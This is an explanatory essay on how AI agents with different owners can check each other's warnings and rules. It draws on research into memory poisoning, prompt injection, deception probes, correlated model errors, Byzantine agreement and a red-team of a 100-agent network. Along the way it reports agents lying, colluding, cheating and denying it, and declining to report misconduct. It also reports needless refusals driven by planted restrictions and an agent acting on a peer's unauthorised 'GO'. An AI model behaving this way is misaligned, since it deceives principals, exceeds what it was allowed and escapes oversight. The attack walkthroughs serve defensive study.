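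A more basic problem with tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. It could therefore have behaved better in the tests it recognised, though the result doesn't show that it did.

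### Honesty between agents with different owners

Tests of single agents leave out the other party to a conversation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had reasons to mislead each other. In each simulation, typically four agents ran competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. They could email each other and trade stock or money. Their instructions told them to run the business profitably and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

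The researchers classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude against customers. A model read each email, and ordinary software checked the emails' factual claims against the simulator's records. Judges from two other model families gave rates of 10.4% and 11.5%, so the overall rate doesn't depend much on the choice of judge.

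About 65% of the misaligned emails were false claims, though not necessarily lies. The researchers had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 131 of them, and their main judge found confirmed intent to deceive in none. But a summary can leave out a great deal, and the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked harmless showed knowing misrepresentation. The sender's intent may not matter much to the receiver, because a false claim about a payment misleads it either way.

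A receiver should worry more that the senders gained little from being able to check their claims. They made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have tested against their own bank records. In 73% of these cases, the sender had read the record within the previous simulated day. Claims made right after a relevant check were false 44.1% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the model and the type of claim. An agent's assurance that it has looked something up is therefore weak evidence that its claim is correct.

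The rate of misaligned emails varied from 3.5% to 38.1% between models. Some models sent few emails, so their exact ranking is unreliable. Unlike in the Gray Swan results, the developer made little difference. The rates of models from the same developer had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, while the developers' averages differed by only about 2 points. More capable models were neither more nor less honest. The three judges disagreed on whether agents treated others from the same developer differently, so this is unclear.

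An agent's behaviour also varied with the emails it had recently received. If one of the last five emails from a partner was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high, which would turn a 10% chance into about 15%. This is a correlation, but it held when each agent was compared only with itself. If it is causal, a receiver that lies to its peers should expect more lies in return, and no published score for a model can account for that.

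Honesty in one respect also didn't predict honesty in another. Agents carried out 56.9% of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, but only 31.5% of those in neutral ones. An agent that proposes a price-fixing scheme may well deliver the stock it promised as part of the deal. To decide whether to believe a warning, a receiver needs evidence about the sender's warnings rather than its record of prompt deliveries.

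### Asking the agent, or its peers

Asking an agent about its behaviour is the simplest way to learn about it, but the answer may be false. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. CyberScoop adds that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. An agent may also give a false report without meaning to deceive, as Ash may have done when it announced that it had deleted a secret that was still there.

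A confession is more informative than a denial. Agents will often deny breaking a rule whether or not they broke it, but they have little to gain from inventing an offence. So it makes sense to act on admissions and give little weight to reports of no wrongdoing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which combined overstepping with deception. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common deception is, but they do show that the agents with the most wrongdoing to report may also be the ones hiding it.

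Other agents could report what an agent leaves out, but they may not. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. The few that considered it decided against it for reasons such as that reporting was not their task, which is weak evidence that they were protecting each other. Whatever the reason, if agents rarely report misconduct that they see, the absence of complaints about Mira is almost no evidence that Mira has behaved well.

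### Reading internal states

A receiver might look inside the sending model instead of relying on its testimony. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a property from a model's activations. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary conversations raised a false alarm, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their test sets.

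Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 200 is deceptive, and that the probe catches 95% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 20,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies and raise 199 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. The researchers considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence. Some of their test cases were also quite artificial, such as instructing the model to lie.

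Probes work best for a developer or owner who can read the activations directly, whereas a peer sees only the message. The sender could report the probe's reading, but a dishonest sender could make it up, so the receiver would need an attestation that the probe ran on the model that wrote the message. Even then, a probe for deception won't flag an honest mistake, such as Mira's sincere but false claim that Tool X leaks passwords.

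### Programs that read each other's code

In theory, agents could do much better if each could read the other's program. Suppose two competing businesses can each share honest warnings (cooperate) or mislead the other (defect), with these payoffs to each side.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays more, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if each player submits a program that receives the other's code before it moves. Suppose both submit this one:

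> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program will face defection and get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It doesn't require repeated interaction, reputation or outside enforcement.

It is also fragile, because an extra space in one program is enough to end the cooperation. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a program that instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their programmers wrote them quite differently. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true. The programs' logic can therefore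 prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true. Löb's theorem says that a logic that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So a proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

Proofs about arbitrary programs are hard to find, so Caspar Oesterheld suggested simulation in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. The 5% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright, and each earlier step copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against this one gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it could have had.

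These results are difficult to apply to AI agents, even though agents are programs and some have weights that anyone can download. Tennenholtz's version would be the easiest to build, because two agents could use attestation to confirm that they run identical weights. But the program that determines what an agent does includes its context, and contexts differ whenever agents have different owners or have read different things. If the agents also required identical contexts, they would have no new information to share with each other.

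A receiver that relies on proofs must prove a statement such as "this agent will not pass on a false warning", and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model. A reader can trace every calculation the model performs and still have no simpler way to predict what it will do than to run it. Some dangers may be impossible to find even with full access. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone training certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even when the tester has the complete model and its training data. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspecting a model's weights will reveal what its maker put in.

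Simulation comes closest to something agents could actually do. A receiver with the sender's weights could run the model on its own test cases, including ones the sender has never seen, instead of relying on a public score. But the theory applies only if the simulated program acts exactly as it would in a real interaction. A model that recognises a simulation might cooperate there and defect afterwards. The receiver would also have to supply the sender's context, and its copy would lack a tampered note in the sender's memory.

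## How can a shared claim or rule be checked?

Suppose the warning about Tool X passes every check on its sender: Mira signed it, Andy is responsible for Mira, and Mira runs the model that Andy says it runs. The tool may still be safe, because Mira can be honestly mistaken. Even if the tool does leak passwords, the receiver doesn't have to obey the instruction "refuse to use it", because Mira is only a peer.

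Memory systems that sign every entry have the same gap. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over a component with write access to memory, such as a plugin, can store false entries with valid signatures.

### Testing a factual claim

The warning about mind viruses and the anchoring prompts made agents more sceptical, but an agent can't learn from such prompts whether Tool X leaks. The most direct way to find out is to reproduce the leak where it can do no harm.

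1. Install the version named in the warning on a disposable virtual machine that holds no real data.
2. Give the tool a dummy password that exists nowhere else.
3. Use the tool with the settings in the warning, and record every file it writes and everything it sends.
4. Search the record for the dummy password, including encoded forms of it.
5. Change one setting at a time to see which of them matters.

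If the password turns up in the outgoing traffic, that version of the tool leaks it with those settings, no matter who sent the warning. Not finding the password is weaker evidence. If the tool leaks in 1 run out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 runs will miss the leak, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Malicious software may also detect that it is running on a test machine and not leak there. An agent that finds nothing should therefore report the version, the settings and the number of runs, not "Tool X is safe".

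The receiver should also write its own test. A planted warning about a leak may come with a script for confirming it, and running the script may be the real attack. A script written in good faith can still repeat its author's mistake, such as counting an encrypted password as a leaked one.

A warning is easier to check when it includes evidence. The Moltbook post about the fake weather skill was useful because it named the file that the skill read and the address it contacted. But an agent can invent a log as easily as a conclusion. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes comparing memory entries with what the agent actually executed. If Mira's note mentions a scan on Monday, the software that runs Mira's tools could confirm whether the scan took place, but not whether it was well designed.

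A second source helps if it could reveal a mistake in the first. Rereading the ExploitGym paper, for example, could not have corrected the OpenAI agents' false belief about their scorer. For Tool X, a good second source might be the tool's code, or an agent that tested the tool before seeing the warning. A vote among agents that have all read the same post adds little evidence.

A few claims can be formally proved. A proof checker is a small program that verifies each step of a proof against fixed rules, so the receiver doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied this to software in a method called proof-carrying code. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

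An agent could share a claim such as "this function never writes outside its own folder" in the same way. But the proof would cover only that property, and somebody still has to choose the right property to prove. For example, a tool that provably never sends a password might still send a scrambled version that lets an attacker guess the password.

### When is an unchecked warning worth acting on?

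An agent can't run 300 tests for every warning, so it often has to act on one that may be false. Say a reporter catches 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, and 2% of all cases are threats. Out of 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Of 670 warnings, 180 (about 27%) are correct. As with the deception probe, most are false alarms because real cases are rare.

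It can still make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong. Let p be the chance that the warning is right, M the cost of missing a real threat, and R the cost of needlessly refusing to use a harmless tool. Refusing costs (1 − p)R on average, and using the tool costs pM. Refusing is therefore better when

M / R > (1 − p) / p

In this example, the right-hand side is 490/180, or about 2.7. If a leak would cost $5,000 and doing without the tool would cost $200, M is 25 times R and the agent should refuse. But if Tool X makes the only backups, and doing without them would cost $20,000, the agent should keep using it.

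We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a check is worth, which is most when both mistakes would be expensive. In the first case, refusing costs $146 on average and using the tool costs $1,343. A test that was always right would avoid both costs, so the agent should pay up to $146 for it, the cost of the cheaper choice. In the backup case, using the tool is the cheaper choice, at $1,343, so a test is worth up to that much.

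A second warning raises the probability of a threat from 27% to 87% if it comes from a reporter that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, because it multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. The probability stays at 27% if the second reporter only repeats the first warning.

The receiver will rarely know a peer's error rates, and an attacker can change them. If planted warnings raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, only 6% of warnings would be correct, and refusing would be justified only if M were more than 16 times R. An attacker could therefore send so many false warnings that agents would have good reason to ignore the true ones.

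### Why no experiment settles a rule

An experiment can show that Tool X leaks, but not whether the leak is reason enough to stop using it. A law firm might stop immediately to protect its clients' secrets, while a hospital might accept some risk of a leak to keep patient records available. The two could need different rules even if they agreed on every fact about the tool.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, offer a way to describe such differences. They divide the things that people and AI agents care about into problem areas, and each agent has at most one goal in each area. Any two goals have a conflict score c, from 0 if they are compatible to 1 if they are mutually exclusive. Each agent also gives each area a weight w between 0 and 1, according to how important it is. The misalignment between two agents in one area is then

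c × √(w₁w₂)

and their overall misalignment is the average across all areas.

Suppose the law firm's agent and the hospital's agent share their principals' goals. Both want to keep passwords secret, so c is 0 in that area. When a tool is suspected, the firm wants to stop it and the hospital wants to keep it running, so c is 1. If both give full weight to the handling of suspect tools, their misalignment is 1 in that area and 0.5 overall. They can usefully exchange facts about leaks, but neither should adopt the other's rule about suspect tools.

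For a larger group, the model gives the chance that two randomly chosen agents have conflicting goals. If seven of ten agents want to stop suspect tools and the other three want to keep them running, 21 of the 45 possible pairs (47%) conflict.

An average over many areas can hide a disagreement in the one that matters. If the firm and the hospital agreed in nine areas out of ten, their overall score would be only 0.1, but the firm's rule would still be wrong for the hospital in the tenth. The weights can mislead too. If the firm cared little about suspect tools and gave them a weight of 0.04, the score in that area would fall from 1 to 0.2, but following the firm's rule would harm the hospital just as much.

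Agreement among agents also doesn't mean they serve the right people. Kierans and colleagues point out that an AI system may be aligned with an adversary instead of its developers or owners.

A receiver can still check parts of a rule by testing the facts behind it and looking for an instruction from its principal that already covers the case. The sender can help by including the reason. Given the rule "Refuse to use Tool X, because its debug logs are public," the hospital can turn off debug logging and keep the tool.

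### Peer instructions in developers' documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should treat instructions from other agents as information, not commands. How much Claude trusts that information depends on its source. It might trust a well-established programming tool, doubt an unreliable website and be suspicious of an agent that shows ill intent. Claude should also be "suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic", so another agent gains no authority by writing "Anthropic requires all agents to refuse Tool X".

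OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
| Developer | The developer who builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
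| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, quoted text and attached files |

This ranking is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, most recently in August 2026, and the summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the ranking.

There is no separate level of authority for other agents. A peer's message that arrives as a tool output has no authority. But the developer's software labels each message, and OpenAI describes the user label partly as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model. If the software puts Mira's warning in an ordinary user message without quotation marks, the model may mistake the warning for a request from the user. OpenAI therefore advises developers to mark untrusted text clearly.

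Users can also give authority to text that would otherwise have none. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally wants the agent to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, which contains instructions for such agents. If another agent can edit that file, it can write rules that agents reading the file will attribute to the user.

In a similar case in the *Model Spec*, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should ask the user to confirm before changing anything. More generally, it should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could do serious harm.

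Under these rules, an agent would also need approval to follow an instruction to "tell the others", unless its task already covers doing so. An agent has to stay within the scope it agreed with its user, and OpenAI counts sending emails as a side effect that the agent should keep to a minimum. If an agent delegates work, it has to make sure its subagents stay within the same scope and stop when told to.

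Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI reports that training models to rank instructions by source makes them more resistant to instructions planted in tool outputs. Yet in July, one of its agents treated a peer's "GO" as authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's system. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so agents can't rely on spotting suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

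### Accepting restrictions but not permissions

A simple policy would let an agent accept restrictions from any peer, but permissions only from its principal. The agent would follow a peer's "Don't use Tool X" immediately, but would wait for its principal's approval before acting on "you may delete old logs."

This policy works even if the agent can't identify the sender. Peers can only remove actions from the set the principal has allowed, so they can't talk the agent into doing anything outside it. At OpenAI in July, agents following this policy would have obeyed a peer's HOLD or VETO but ignored a GO.

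Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about those that ask it to be more conservative. In its example, the operator has allowed Claude to curse, but the user's message includes text that is presented as coming from the operator and tells Claude not to. Claude can comply because it would do the same if the user had asked.

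That reasoning doesn't fully extend to peers. A user is entitled to ask Claude not to curse, and is the one affected by the result. If a peer persuades an agent to give up Tool X, the change affects a principal who never asked for it. Anthropic also considers excessive caution a risk and writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe.

Restrictions can also accumulate until an agent is useless. If 50 peers each wrongly banned a random 2% of its tools, only about 36% would remain, and a single malicious peer could ban every tool.

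Two of the scenarios Das and colleagues used to test planted notes involve harmful refusals. In one, the agent refuses a verified request from an emergency room. The researchers rated this 8 out of 10 for harm, the same as deleting a company's only off-site backup. In the other, the agent overrides an order because of an outdated rule.

A false restriction can also isolate an honest agent. If Doug accepts the rule "ignore all messages from Mira", it won't see Mira's reply, so Mira can't correct the error. An attacker could use this to silence the one agent that had noticed the attack.

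The wording of a rule doesn't reliably show whether it makes an agent safer. "Don't bother the owner about deletions" and "never run the security scanner" both sound like restrictions, but each removes a safeguard. To classify a rule, the receiver has to ask what could happen under it that couldn't happen before.

An agent would do better to treat a peer's restriction as a temporary pause. It would accept the pause only if stopping does little harm and is easy to undo, and it would tell its principal. It would refuse a pause that stops a protective task, such as making backups, or cuts off a source of corrections.

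The cost rule from earlier limits how long the pause should last. Suppose a leak would cost $5,000, the warning has a 27% chance of being right, and each hour without Tool X costs $50. Pausing is then better than using the tool immediately only if the pause lasts less than about 37 hours. The agent should test the tool or get an answer from its principal well before then.

### Vetting what enters memory

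Checking matters most before an agent stores a claim, because the agent may later rely on the claim with no record of its source. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. They completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they check a memory entry before the agent stores it, when the agent retrieves it, or just before it affects a decision. Retrieval needs its own check because memory systems usually retrieve entries similar to the current task, whether or not those entries are trustworthy.

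*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection fail on false memory entries that look like ordinary facts or policies, because they contain no suspicious command. It recommends checking each entry against what the agent has permission to store and do. However, its tests used only one model and left out the tools through which a real attack would arrive.

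Even a careful check of each entry can miss an attack spread across several entries. Some attacks in *MemPoison* worked only when the agent retrieved several false records together, each plausible on its own.

A filter can also be too strict. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the filter gave all 23 candidate entries a low trust score and rejected them, so nothing from the attacker or anyone else entered memory. An agent with that filter would lose a true warning about Tool X as soon as its context ended.

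The auditor that Das and colleagues tested was more selective, but it cut the success rate of planted goals by only about half. Notes that the researchers wrote to evade the auditor got through about as often as the agents' own notes. This suggests that the agents had little to gain from disguising their notes further.

Other defences do much worse when attackers adapt to them. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tailoring their methods to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop a determined attacker.

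Some false entries will get through, so operators also need to find them later. After an agent has behaved harmfully, *MemAudit* (2026) tries to identify which stored memories were responsible.

Another approach limits what an agent may do based on a memory entry, without judging whether the entry is true. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) ties each entry's authority to its origin, and software checks that authority before the agent acts. This is meant to stop laundering, in which an untrusted claim comes to look trusted because the agent has summarised or repeated it, or because other entries seem to confirm it.

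In tests with eight models, no attack succeeded against the authority check, and the agents could still take all the legitimate actions in the test. Laundered entries succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored how trustworthy the content looked, and 47% of the time against one that tracked each entry's history. The authority check took about a millionth of a second, while a model took about two seconds to judge the content.

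A related design keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any action that breaks the security rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

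Neither design can verify whether a warning is true. With CaMeL, a planted message can't add a step to the program, but if the program already includes "use Tool X unless it is unsafe", a false warning can still make it skip the tool. The check on an entry's origin probably has a similar gap. It stops unauthorised actions, but an agent doesn't need authorisation to do nothing, so a false note could still lead it to refuse.

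## Can agreement or reputation replace checking?

An agent that can't test the warning about Tool X might ask other agents whether they believe it, or look up how reliable Mira has been. Either takes much less work than running the tool 300 times. But agreement is weak evidence if the agents make the same mistakes or if one attacker secretly controls them, and an agent's reputation is only informative if somebody has checked its claims.

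### Agreeing despite liars

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many liars a group can tolerate and still agree. They imagined generals surrounding a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his order.

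Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the true reports are still the majority. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same set of reports, so they make the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so ten agents can tolerate three.

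Signatures remove this limit. A lieutenant can't misreport a signed order, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. But signatures don't stop liars from outvoting honest agents. If ten agents sign their opinions of Tool X and seven are lying, the three honest agents can establish what everyone said, but the liars will still win the vote.

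The theorem guarantees only that the agents agree, even if what they agree on is false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only make every processor use the same value. If Mira is honestly mistaken, ten agents could follow the procedure perfectly and all agree that a safe tool leaks passwords.

The theorem also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure, which language models may not do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The groups contained no liars and no agent had a reason to prefer any number, but only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent agreeing on a number that one of them had started with. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents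 that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Groups with real liars mostly ran out of time instead of settling on a bad value.

More capable models may be better at running the agreement procedure, but there is little reason to use a model for this. Ordinary software can run the procedure, with the models supplying only their assessments.

### How many independent opinions are there?

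A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent only if the agents' errors are at least partly independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always go wrong together. A group of n agents is then worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this from how much the average vote varies by chance. If each agent is right with probability p, the average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as having fewer voters.

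For twenty agents with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 20/10.5, or about two. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate the effect on accuracy. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority of twenty is right about 97% of the time when the agents are independent, but only about 73% of the time when their correlation is 0.5.

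That estimate is rough, because accuracy also depends on why the errors are correlated. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that sometimes all copy one opinion and otherwise judge independently. If they copy half the time, the correlation is again 0.5, but the majority is right about 83% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) describes a worse case, in which some questions mislead most of the group. On those questions, the majority will almost certainly be wrong if enough agents vote. OpenAI's agents faced such a question when they read the published ExploitGym paper to find out how their scorer worked.

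### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten choices, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

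Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even if different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A receiver therefore can't assume two models are independent just because they have different names and makers.

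Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent voters of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time, and more sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

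Kohli found that the people in that study were more independent than the models. By the same measure, human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions. But many of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' votes on software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If five agents from five companies support the warning about Tool X, a receiver may have fewer than two independent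 opinions.

### Giving confident agents more weight

A group might do better if it gave more weight to agents that know the answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this in groups of seven agents, six of them supposedly malicious. Each agent stated its confidence and adopted the answer of any neighbour that was more confident, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When all the agents could see each other's answers, their average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on school maths, but only from 26% to 30% on questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. On those questions, accuracy fell in some groups with fewer connections.

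Each test used only ten hand-picked questions, and the "malicious" agents were a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answering as well as it could. This explains how the groups appeared to tolerate far more than a third of their members being malicious. The one-third limit applies to agents that may lie or misbehave in any way, whereas these agents answered honestly and were often right.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method with an agent that always claimed full confidence in poor answers. The group had seven agents, including four strong ones running on GPT-5. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% when all the agents were connected.

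The paper's own method doesn't use agents' stated confidence. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards some of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. In the same test, the strong agents' accuracy barely changed, going from 83% to 82%. In a competition maths test with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three liars, relying on stated confidence cut the honest agents' accuracy from 100% to 10%, while this method cut it only to 93%. The honest agents had solved every problem alone, so they would have done best not to talk. Weaker agents had more to gain, and in a test with small open-weight models, their accuracy on maths rose from 42% to 55%.

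*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) also has agents score each other's answers. Its method's main advantage is speed. It took about 221 seconds per request regardless of the number of liars, while methods that rely on a leader slowed with each additional liar. It also chose more accurate answers than ordinary voting, but the paper assumed which answer voters would accept in that comparison instead of having agents vote.

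These methods helped most on questions where an agent can recognise a good answer, as it often can in maths by working through the steps. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may still discard correct answers. Their method relies on every agent checking what it receives, so it doesn't replace checking. It would help less with Tool X, since an agent can't find out whether a tool leaks by thinking harder about the claim. Whether the rule "refuse to use it" is right may also depend on the principal.

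### A live network under attack

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they could post on a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. They also voted on each other's posts and comments, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of shared history and established reputations.

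The first attack was a worm. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back private data from its owner's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the worm's reproduction number was about 1, enough for it to persist but not to grow. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that such messages passed through more than 100 agents, but the original account describes only these six.

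In the second attack, the researchers exploited a trusted agent's reputation by manipulating it into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents made up their own evidence, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", but its comment received more downvotes than upvotes, so a voting system meant to help agents judge each other helped hide the correct view. The researchers never posted anything themselves, so the public record contained only the names of agents they had misled.

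The third attack exploited agents that tried to be careful. The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the normal sign-up. Each account messaged the victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as able to confirm it. An agent that asked them for confirmation was asking the attacker again. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been talking to privately and a summary of each conversation. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

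Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't give a rate for either response but reports that many agents complied. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when they checked a suspicious email with the account it described as compromised.

The fourth attack hid its source. The researchers told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding this message, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The target never saw any sign of the attacker. A signature would not have helped, because the first agent really did write the messages it sent.

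A few agents also became more cautious without being told to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, and another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents could pick up the same norms before anyone attacked them. This is some of the best evidence that agents can make each other safer by sharing rules, but the researchers don't report how much less often the attacks succeeded, or compare the network with one that had no manifesto. The manifesto also spread through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, so its popularity wasn't evidence that it was right.

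### Why fake identities are cheap

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. This undermines voting, however good the voting rule is. Byzantine agreement without signatures requires more than three times as many members as liars. Seven honest agents can reach it with three liars, since the group has ten members. If the attacker registers a fourth account, the group has eleven members but needs thirteen.

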